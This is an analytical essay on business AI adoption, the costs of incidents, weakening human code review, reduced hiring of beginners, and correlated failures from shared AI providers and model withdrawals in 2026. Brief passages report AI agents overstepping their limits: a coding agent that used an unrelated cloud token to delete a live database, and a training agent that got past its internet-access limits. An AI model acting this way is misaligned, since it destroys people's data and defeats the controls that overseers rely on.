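The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey samples about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels that each report every 12 weeks for a year (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). From mid-November 2025, the survey asked businesses whether they had used AI in any business function in the last two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

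The earlier figures are much lower, partly because the question was narrower. It asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a bakery that used AI only for its accounts could answer no. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) compared the answers of businesses with at least 250 employees. About 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. Much of the rise was due to the change in wording. By October, about 41% said yes to the new question.

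The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the first results using the new term, 24.2% of businesses said yes, and the share who said they did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* cautions that nobody has shown the new name caused the rise. The early October figure is therefore a sensible place to end the comparison.

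The share of firms that use AI understates the share of people who work at such firms, because large firms are more likely to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Firms expected the unweighted share to reach 22% within six months, which was about right. The same pattern appears across the OECD's mostly rich member countries, where 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of large ones used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

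Other surveys report much higher use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms actively used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. A Goldman Sachs survey put adoption among US small businesses at 86% (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026), but it covered 2,473 alumni of the bank's programme for small businesses, who are probably keener on new tools than most owners. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of individuals who use generative AI for work at about 41%. Some may do so without their employer's knowledge, and a firm can't plan a fallback for a tool it doesn't know its workers use.

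| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Census series, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees, early October 2026 | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census series weighted by employment, from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US businesses, November 2025 to January 2026 | Any business function | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, from Allen | US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | About 41% |
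| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | Firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, from The Tribune | Alumni of a US small-business programme, August 2026 | Business uses AI | 86% |

None of these figures distinguishes a firm that drafts letters with AI from one that lets an agent make payments. A Deloitte survey of companies around the world that already use AI comes closer. Jackson reports that almost a quarter of them used agents at least moderately, while only one in five had what Deloitte called a "mature model for governance of autonomous agents". Without knowing how far these two groups overlap, we can't tell how many agents run without good oversight. The firms also rated themselves. Among the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey, about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use AI, though only 18% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

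Many firms now use AI, but most use it in limited ways, so many can still decide which processes to keep running by hand before they come to rely on agents.

### Benefits after the cost of incidents

Jackson argues that these decisions will affect who benefits most from AI. He criticises national strategies that treat AI as a sprint to the most advanced system. Over many years, the winner receives benefits but also suffers harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. Its long-run position depends on how far the benefits exceed the harm, so a country or firm that starts later but handles incidents better could overtake it.

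In his illustration, the runner-up gets the technology later than the winner but has incident costs only 5% lower. If costs are slightly smaller than benefits, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. If costs are slightly larger, the winner's total losses grow each year while the runner-up makes a small gain.

The illustration works because costs and benefits are almost equal. Suppose that AI brings the leader benefits of 100 a year and incident costs of 95, leaving 5. A follower with costs 5% lower keeps 9.75 a year, so even if it started two years late, it would overtake the leader in total gains in just over four years. If the leader's incidents cost only 20 a year, the leader keeps 80 and the follower 81, and the follower needs 162 years to overtake. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in futures where incidents cost little, and he describes the costs so far as modest,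 which suggests that we are in such a future at present. A firm that defers AI today hoping to save 5% on incident costs is probably making a mistake.

The case for care is stronger if care makes a large difference. Imagine that an early adopter gains 10 a year from AI and loses 6 to incidents, for a net gain of 4. A careful firm spends two years preparing, then gains 9 a year and loses 2, for a net gain of 7. After *t* years the first has accumulated 4*t* and the second 7(*t* − 2). The totals are equal at *t* = 14/3, so the careful firm overtakes after about four years and eight months. The result changes a lot under different assumptions:

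| Assumption changed | When the careful firm overtakes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4 years 8 months |
| Other firms' incidents cost the careful firm 1 a year while it prepares | 5 years 4 months |
| Half of each firm's incident costs fall on outsiders | 16 years |
| The early adopter learns, and its incident costs fall by 1 a year from 6 to 2 | Never |
| The careful firm can take the same precautions without waiting | Ahead from the start |

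The last two rows matter most. If firms learn to avoid incidents mainly by having them, an early adopter's head start is worth more than a careful firm's preparation. But if the savings come from narrow permissions and working fallbacks, a firm may not need to wait two years to get them. The example supports careful adoption much more than delay. Jackson's paper allows for both routes, since late adopters can learn from others' mistakes and any firm can limit what its agents may do.

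The row on outsiders shows why firms may still adopt carelessly. The careful firm's approach would leave society as a whole better off within five years, but the early adopter looks better in its own accounts for 16 years. Jackson notes a related problem from debates about protecting infrastructure after the September 2001 terrorist attacks. A firm may not invest in protection because it expects to suffer anyway from the failures of less careful firms.

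Average costs also don't show the risk of ruin. An average incident cost of 6 a year could come from small errors every year, or from nine years without incidents followed by a loss of 60. The early adopter would learn from the small errors but might not survive a loss of 60.

### What happened to human review at one company

Software companies offer an early view of how firms use the time AI saves, because they keep detailed records of who wrote and checked each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that he wanted AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212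 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline of 21.2. Part of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by about 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

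Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first adopted AI, and most of the gain came as they used it more. This supports the idea that adoption builds skill, though more productive developers may also use AI more. The small initial increase also gives reason to doubt that the careful firm in the earlier example could gain 9 from its first day. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was small and not statistically significant. Operators of old infrastructure may therefore gain less from these tools than the overall estimate suggests, while still taking on the risk of incidents.

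Human review didn't keep up with the company's total pull requests, which grew to 3.1 times the baseline while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total had also grown, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

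The usual signs of trouble changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged declined gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after an AI-written change.

This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. As He and colleagues caution, it doesn't show that human review was unnecessary, because these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They would also miss rare disasters. If one change in every 10,000 contained a flaw that could shut down a customer's business, the dataset would contain about 20 such flaws, far too few to affect the rate of reversals. Human review is part of the slack in Perrow's sense, since it delays each change and gives a second person a chance to catch an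 error before it does harm. The company may have lost some of that slack without any change in the measures it was tracking.

The study also does not show that human review would have caught those flaws. Automated reviewers may be better at catching some kinds of error, and a tired colleague who approves a change without comment offers little protection. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limit on spending, so it is a poor guide to the average firm.

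Evidence from open-source projects suggests that the decline in human review is uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, both before and after coding agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Human review fell most clearly for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, from about 50% of their work to below 30%. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests made by a human working with AI closed without any explicit review. Projects approved such work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from outsiders than when it came from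 core members.

He and colleagues recommend that firms set targets for how much they review and how thoroughly, alongside their targets for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human. In Perrow's terms, the best candidates are changes that the firm can undo quickly and can't affect much else. For example, a new button colour probably doesn't need a human reviewer, but a change to how an agent authorises payments does.

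### Jobs and the training of beginners

Job loss differs from other AI-related shocks because it can build up through thousands of separate decisions not to advertise a post. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), small firms were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid somebody off. Six in ten of those using AI said they produced more without adding staff. Employees in such firms may notice little change, while people looking for their first job may find fewer openings.

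The August 2026 update to Stanford's "Canaries" study, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, fits this pattern. It found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Its title also includes the phrase "No Widespread Displacement", and the surveys of firms are consistent with this. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added staff.

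These findings are compatible because a large fall in the hiring of beginners can leave total employment almost unchanged. Suppose a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 50 beginners a year and now hires 40. Its workforce is 1% smaller than it would have been, so an executive could truthfully report no real effect, but graduates have a fifth fewer openings at that firm.

The 19% gap compares groups of workers, so it doesn't measure how many jobs AI has destroyed. It would widen if young people who failed to find work in software took jobs in less exposed occupations. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom. Firms may also have hired fewer beginners because of what they expect AI to do, and some of that hiring could return if AI does less than they expected. The executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI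 to cut employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, whereas employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

Even a small drop in the hiring of beginners could be hard for society to absorb, because much of the usual help is for people who lose jobs. People who were never hired get no redundancy pay, and in many countries unemployment insurance depends on having worked. Firms would be harmed later, when they have fewer experienced people to check AI's work. Beginners often learn by doing simple tasks that AI now does well, and today's beginners would be doing that checking in the 2030s.

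Firms could start by estimating how many experienced staff they will need in future and using that to decide how many trainees to hire. If a firm has 30 senior reviewers and loses three a year, and about half its trainees stay and qualify, it has to take on six trainees a year to keep that number. It still needs six when an agent can do most of a trainee's first-year work, though it might need fewer if it came to need fewer reviewers.

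Trainees also need to do some of the work themselves. They could write part of their code unaided, or review a change before seeing the automated review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Beginners learn little from such approvals, so senior staff would need time set aside to explain what is wrong. Regularly running a process without its agent would train beginners and keep the fallback usable. In the pharmacy, a trainee might do the ordering by hand for one week in every eight.

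These suggestions are untested, and a competitor can avoid their cost by poaching staff that another firm has trained. A shared fund reduces that advantage. Britain, for example, has charged large employers a payroll levy since 2017 to fund apprenticeships. A levy can pay for the places, but firms would still have to reserve enough real work for apprentices to learn from, rather than giving it to AI agents.

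## Dependence on a few shared AI providers

A pharmacy that regularly orders drugs by hand can cope when its AI agent stops working, but its region may not cope if forty other pharmacies use the same agent and have let that skill lapse. This would be a correlated failure, in which many organisations fail at once because they depend on the same thing. In a cascade, like the one that began with the car factory's broken scanner, trouble instead passes from one organisation to the next. Jackson likens AI incidents to fires, which can spread from an untended campfire or start large, as when an industrial plant catches fire. A correlated failure starts large, so nobody can contain it while it is small.

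### What organisations share

The most familiar shared dependency is cloud computing, which organisations rent from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In October 2025, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions disrupted banks, messaging apps and government websites that had little else in common.

Organisations can also depend on the same model. A hospital and its ambulance service might use it through different clouds, so that an outage at one cloud would not cut off both. A flaw in the model, or a decision to withdraw it, would still affect both.

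Two organisations may depend on the same software component without either having considered it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines in hospitals and airlines. Two hospitals with different AI models could be exposed in the same way if they use the same software package to connect those models to patient records.

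Shared training data causes problems that are harder to notice than an outage. Two competing models could misread the same rare drug name because their developers trained both on the same web pages. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that prediction systems with shared training data tended to fail the same individuals. Checking one model's answer against another company's model may therefore catch fewer errors than users expect.

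### Twenty hospitals

Suppose that 20 hospitals in a region each rely on an AI system for admissions, and that each system is down 1% of the time. On average, 0.2 systems are down at any moment. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* systems are down is C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems from 20. Summing this for *k* = 5 to 20 gives the chance that five or more are down at once, which is about 1.4 in a million.

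If all 20 hospitals depend on one provider that is down 1% of the time, the average number down at any moment is still 0.2, but all 20 are down together for more than three and a half days a year. Ambulances can go past one closed hospital to the next, but not when every hospital in the region is closed. The harm therefore rises much faster than the number of hospitals affected, which the average doesn't show.

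The shared provider also makes the region look safer, because nothing is wrong 99% of the time. With independent systems, at least one hospital is in trouble 18% of the time, so managers get regular practice and reminders.

| Arrangement | Average number down | Five or more down | All 20 down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 independent systems | 0.2 | 1.4 in a million | Practically never |
| One shared provider | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
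| Two independent providers, ten hospitals each | 0.2 | 2 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every hospital can switch between two independent providers | 0.002 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, but both providers rent from a cloud that is itself down 0.1% of the time | 0.022 | 11 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 |

Splitting the hospitals between two providers makes large outages twice as common, though nearly all of them then affect ten hospitals instead of 20. Being able to switch providers helps far more. In the last row, switching still helps a lot, but the providers' shared cloud makes a region-wide outage 11 times as likely, and the hospitals may not know where their providers rent computing.

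### Why the best tool for each can be worse for all

Hospitals could still be right to choose the shared provider. If it were down only 0.2% of the time, each hospital that joined would cut its own downtime by four fifths. Total downtime across the region would also fall, but there would be a 1-in-500 chance at any moment that all 20 hospitals had lost service at once, a risk that no single hospital's downtime figures would show.

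A shared tool can also do harm without breaking down. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modeled firms that rank the same pool of candidates and take turns hiring the highest-ranked one left on their lists. Each firm can use its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of other firms' errors, or a more accurate algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The paper shows that, under some conditions, each firm does best to use the algorithm whatever the others do, yet the firms would hire better people overall if none of them used it.

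A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two hospitals are hiring, and one outstanding surgeon is among many ordinary applicants. Each hospital's panel would spot her half the time, independently of the other panel. A tool shared by both hospitals would spot her 70% of the time. If both hospitals want her, each is equally likely to get her.

With two panels, the chance that one of the hospitals hires her is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%, which gives each hospital 37.5%. If one hospital switches to the tool, its chance rises to 52.5% and the other's falls to 32.5%. The other hospital can then raise its chance to 35% by switching too, which lowers the first hospital's chance to 35% and leaves a 30% chance that neither hires her. Both hospitals are now worse off than they were with two panels, but neither can gain if only it goes back to its panel.

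The trap occurs only within a fairly narrow range of accuracy, when the tool spots the surgeon between about 67% and 75% of the time. If it were more accurate, both hospitals would gain from using it, and if it were less accurate, one of them would do better to keep its panel.

Later work suggests that the loss from this mechanism is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes a suggestion it attributes to Peng and Garg, that monoculture can be arbitrarily worse than diversity. If firms can choose freely whether to adopt the common tool, the loss is modest, as in the surgeon example, where it is five percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a tight bound on the loss in a similar hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

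A shared tool can also keep the diversity it seems to replace, if it combines several judgments. Suppose the two hospitals shared a tool that consulted both panels and the original algorithm. It would miss the surgeon only when all three did, which would happen 7.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3). In simulations for *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, a shared combination of many algorithms did best, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm did noticeably worse.

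These results are reassuring about the average quality of decisions, but less reassuring for an applicant whom every hospital rejects for the same mistaken reason, since her loss barely changes the average. They also leave out breakdowns. A combined tool that every hospital uses could go offline for all of them at once, so the outage example supports spreading dependence better than the surgeon example does.

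The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that reliance on a few AI providers could create systemic risk, especially if firms can't switch providers quickly. It also warned that weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

### Infrastructure that needs AI that needs infrastructure

*Load-Bearing*, a paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as increasingly essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks in the United States. AI in turn needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure in either AI or the infrastructure can bring down the other.

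After a storm cuts the power to a city, the grid operator might use an AI model to plan the order in which to reconnect each district. If the model's data centre has a day's fuel for its generators, but the telephone network linking it to the control room has batteries that last only eight hours, the operator will then lose access to the model even though the model and the control room both still work. The telephone network can't recharge its batteries until the operator restores its power.

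Power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators pay some stations to keep equipment that can start them without power from the grid. Engineers call this black start. By the same principle, an operator should be able to plan a recovery on paper, or with tools that run in the control room on their own power supply.

Paper backups only help if someone knows how to use them. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human workers, which would increase reliance on AI and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and those utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They think the stakes are higher now. When a bank's model fails, a customer might get an unnecessary fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility could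 leave people without power or water. This contrast understates the risk from failures at banks. If many banks used the same fraud model and it began to reject ordinary payments, people across the country might be unable to buy food.

Pendleton and colleagues urge federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies to act on their recommendations before changes become difficult and prohibitively expensive. They argue that investment in AI has enough momentum to cover the cost of making AI more resilient. The case for acting early is convincing for buildings, since a second power connection costs much less before construction than after. It is less clear for the models themselves, because many operators will replace them every year or two anyway and can correct mistakes then. The workforce is probably the urgent part, because a utility that has lost its experienced controllers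 can't get them back by signing a new software contract.

Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for engineers to map, harden and stress-test the systems that AI depends on, so that a failure in one component doesn't become a system-wide outage.

Others want the government to officially designate AI itself as critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes this case in a report on what it calls the AI backbone. ARI (2026) also wants closer coordination between government and business, more information sharing and more security research. The group points to the concentration of frontier developers and computing in the United States, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), and warns that one attack could have cascading effects on several industries. It wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure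 Security Agency to lead, which could be awkward because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

A designation would bring federal help in protecting AI companies from attack, but it wouldn't in itself give a hospital a backup when its provider is unavailable. Providers can also become unavailable without an attack on their systems, as happened in the best-known cases of 2026.

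### When a provider withdraws a model

Unlike an outage, which engineers can repair, a withdrawal of service lasts until the people responsible decide to end it, so customers can't easily tell whether to wait or rebuild.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 was a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic supplied to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days.

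The effect on customers depended on how they used the model. People who opened a new session in Anthropic's own products got their default model or an older one, Opus 4.8. Existing Fable 5 sessions and requests from other companies' software ended in errors, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A doctor who used Fable 5 to draft a letter would have noticed little, but a hospital tool that sent every discharge summary to Fable 5, with no alternative in its code, would have stopped working on a Friday night.

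National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check their model names, routing rules and fallback settings for remaining references to the suspended models. It warned in particular about software that automatically adopts the latest model. A company with such software could have come to depend on Fable 5 without anyone deciding to use it.

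The recall was only a mild test of society's dependence on AI. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic objected to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. But nobody outside the company's early testers had used the model for more than three days, so few businesses could have reorganised their work around it. All of Anthropic's other models also stayed available. An equally sudden order against a model that hospitals had used for two years would do much more damage.

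The suspension also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems. The government let Anthropic restore access for a set of US organisations on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other domestic and international partners. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the question of technological sovereignty. A British hospital that uses a US supplier has no say in what the US government allows that supplier to sell.

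Customers also got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique behind the government's concern in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then went to Opus 4.8.

### Threats, pauses and routine retirements

OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX shows how notice can give users time to prepare for losing a provider. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had bought the coding tool Cursor, that it planned to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust of the new owner as the reason, and says the developers who used OpenAI's models in Cursor are the most affected. They had 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle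 for Agentic Coding* (2026), they also had a partial substitute: they could keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* recounts, and announced a new agreement on 2 December. The agreement would give Cursor, by then called Grok Build, the whole GPT-6 family, including the Astra model. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) describes its terms as including stronger protections on how customers use the models and their outputs. Cursor's customers kept the models they had, but a firm that believed OpenAI in August and moved its developers to another tool paid for a switch it turned out not to need.

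OpenAI's pause of September 2026 probably affected customers least. After an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access, OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Inference means running a trained model, so the phrase could in principle cover customers' agents. But neither IANS nor Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that any customer lost service, and both treated the pause mainly as a halt to development. Condon also reports that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

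Providers also withdraw models routinely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company regularly retires older models and gives customers notice so that they can switch. In June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that other companies' software would lose access to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI doesn't redirect requests to another model, so software that still names an old one will get an error. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working on the same day.

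| Case | Who decided | Notice | What customers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | None | The model, for about 18 days |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | None | A cyber-defence tool, for two weeks or longer |
| OpenAI models in Cursor | OpenAI | 76 days | None of their existing models, in the end |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | None | No reported loss of service |
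| GPT-5 and o3 retirement | OpenAI | Six months | The models, and any versions customers had trained from them |

A developer can pause training overnight with little harm to its customers, who at most wait longer for the next model. Switching off a widely used model is more disruptive. If such a model turns out to have a dangerous fault, the developer may need to withdraw it immediately, even though a hospital that depends on it needs months to replace it. The developer can reduce this conflict by keeping an older model ready to take over, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, or by disabling only the faulty functions. Both measures cost money, and an older model from the same family may have the same fault.

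### Fallbacks and what they cost

A second supplier protects an organisation from outages, withdrawals and disputes at the first. The organisation has to pay for two contracts and test its software with both models, because a replacement rarely behaves exactly like the original. Even switching between two models from the same company takes work and can raise costs. TecAdmin notes that some of OpenAI's newer models reject settings that GPT-5 accepted, and that the recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. A hospital that sent GPT-5 mini a billion tokens (pieces of text) a month and received 100 million back would have paid $450 a month. The recommended replacement would cost $1,500. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $150, but the hospital would first have to check that it works well enough.

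Second suppliers work less well when everyone needs them at once. Suppose that two providers each serve ten of a region's hospitals and have the capacity to serve 12. Each hospital could truthfully report that it has the other provider as a backup. But if one provider fails, the other can take on only two more hospitals, leaving eight without service. If it accepts all ten, its service may become very slow for everyone. Somebody has to decide in advance which hospitals get the spare capacity, or pay the providers to keep more of it idle.

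Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a hospital has a copy on its own computers. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag suggests that the hospital would lose little capability on many tasks. The hospital would need hardware that mostly sits idle and staff who can run the model, and it would have to install its own security fixes. Renting the hardware is cheaper but makes the hospital dependent on a cloud provider again. If every hospital picked the same open-weight model as its fallback, an attacker who found a flaw in that model could use it against all of them.

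A rough calculation shows why hospitals may not buy enough of this protection. Suppose a hospital's AI system is down 1% of the time, and the hospital loses £30,000 for each day of downtime, or about £110,000 a year. A fallback that costs £50,000 a year and keeps four fifths of the work going would save it about £88,000, so the hospital buys one. If the provider then becomes ten times as reliable, the saving falls to less than £9,000, and the hospital cancels the fallback because it now costs more than it saves. The other 19 hospitals do the same. The region then has no fallback for the roughly nine hours a year when all 20 hospitals lose their AI systems at once. A fallback would be worth most during those hours, because patients have nowhere else to go. A health ministry or an insurer therefore has more reason to pay for one than any single hospital does.

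Manual operation is the only fallback that needs no AI supplier, so it can continue during a fault that affects every model, but it is slow. If an AI agent has allowed one pharmacist to do the work of three, she can do about a third of that work by hand, and only if she has kept up the skill. The pharmacy therefore needs a list of the drugs she should order first, such as insulin and anaesthetics, and enough stock of everything else to last until the system returns. Larger stocks tie up money, and some drugs expire.

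Staged updates limit the damage from a bad change. If a supplier sends its new version to one hospital on Monday, four more on Tuesday and the remaining 15 on Thursday, a fault that appears within a day reaches one hospital instead of 20. CrowdStrike adopted staged releases for its threat-detection updates after one of them failed in 2024. Staging also causes delay, which matters most for security fixes, since attackers can study a fix and use it against anyone who hasn't installed it. Suppliers could release urgent fixes faster than new features, but even an urgent fix should probably go to a few machines for an hour first, because the faulty CrowdStrike update was itself meant to detect new threats. Staging doesn't help with faults that emerge slowly, such as a model giving slightly worse advice about a rare disease, or with a government order that applies to everyone at once.

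Drills show whether these fallbacks work. At a NATO conference in November 2026, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber, Jean Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, called for realistic exercises in setting priorities, sharing information, providing extra support and keeping services running (The Brussels Times, 2026). He also said NATO must be able to withstand disruption to its AI-enabled capabilities. A hospital could start by switching off its AI admissions system in one department on a quiet afternoon, with extra staff, and timing how long patients wait. The hospital would have to pay the extra staff, and some patients would face slightly more risk, so it has to choose the department carefully.

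Such a drill would reveal an expired password or a pharmacist who has forgotten the order form. It would not reveal the second provider's shortage of capacity, because that provider could easily handle one hospital's requests. To test capacity, a drill would need all the hospitals to switch providers on the same afternoon, and the second provider would have to agree to take part.

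## What companies owe when they deploy AI agents

The damage an AI agent does depends heavily on the company that deploys it, even if that company has never trained a model. For example, a retailer might rent a model from a frontier developer and use it to run an agent that handles refunds on its website. The retailer decides how many shops the agent serves, whether it issues refunds on its own or waits for a clerk, which accounts it can access, what it records and how staff can stop it.

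These choices can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose the agent can approve refunds of up to £100 and process 3,000 an hour. If a fraudster finds a message that reliably fools it, the retailer could lose £300,000 in an hour. A daily refund limit that only a manager can raise would cap the loss at, say, £10,000 a day. If the agent can send money only to the card that paid for the goods, the fraudster also has to buy something first.

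A company can also give an agent power without meaning to. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent ran into a login problem in a test environment, found an access token for the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. A token that couldn't delete live data would have prevented the loss whichever model the agent used, though a more cautious model might also have stopped and asked.

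Most attempts to assess AI companies concern frontier developers. Simons and colleagues attribute this partly to the computing power needed for training, which governments can locate and restrict because only a few companies have it. Turning a model into an agent needs no large training run, so many companies can do it and governments have no single place to intervene. Simons and colleagues also cite the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. Once the retailer has let its refund clerks go, for example, it can't easily return to approving each payment by hand.

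### From countries to companies

In August 2026 Simons and colleagues adapted the framework that Gandhi and colleagues had tried on Australia, so that it measures what a company adds to or takes from society's resilience. They kept the definitions of vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity but replaced the examples, because a company has no equivalent of a country's population health or emergency services.

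In their version, a company increases vulnerability by spreading agents widely and making customers dependent on them. It builds coping capacity by helping customers notice a failure and recover from it, and adaptive capacity by making failures less likely or helping others learn from them. Adaptive measures that make lasting changes, such as a tool that shifts the advantage from attackers to defenders, are called transformative.

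The indicators draw on the practices that the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, gives high priority in its 2026 risk-management profile for AI agents. Each practice was sorted by whether it mainly affects background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm, and similar practices were grouped into indicators. The profile had little on vulnerability or transformation, so two new indicators were added, on the reach of a company's agents and on AI tools for defence. The published mapping also lists no matching practice for a third indicator, customer governance.

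The table applies all 16 indicators to the refund agent. The last column contains invented suggestions.

| Capacity | Indicator | What it measures | For the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | Deployment reach | How widely the company deploys agents, and in how critical a setting | Start with one shop before extending it to all 80 |
| Vulnerability | Autonomy scope | What agents may do without further human approval | Refunds up to £100; a clerk approves the rest |
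| Vulnerability | Anthropomorphic framing | Whether the company presents agents as workers or as tools | Label it as software, without a human name |
| Vulnerability | Use boundaries | Permitted and prohibited uses | Refunds only; it may not accuse anyone of fraud |
| Coping | Rapid intervention | Means of halting or containing agents as they run | Any shift manager can stop payments, and clerks take over the queue |
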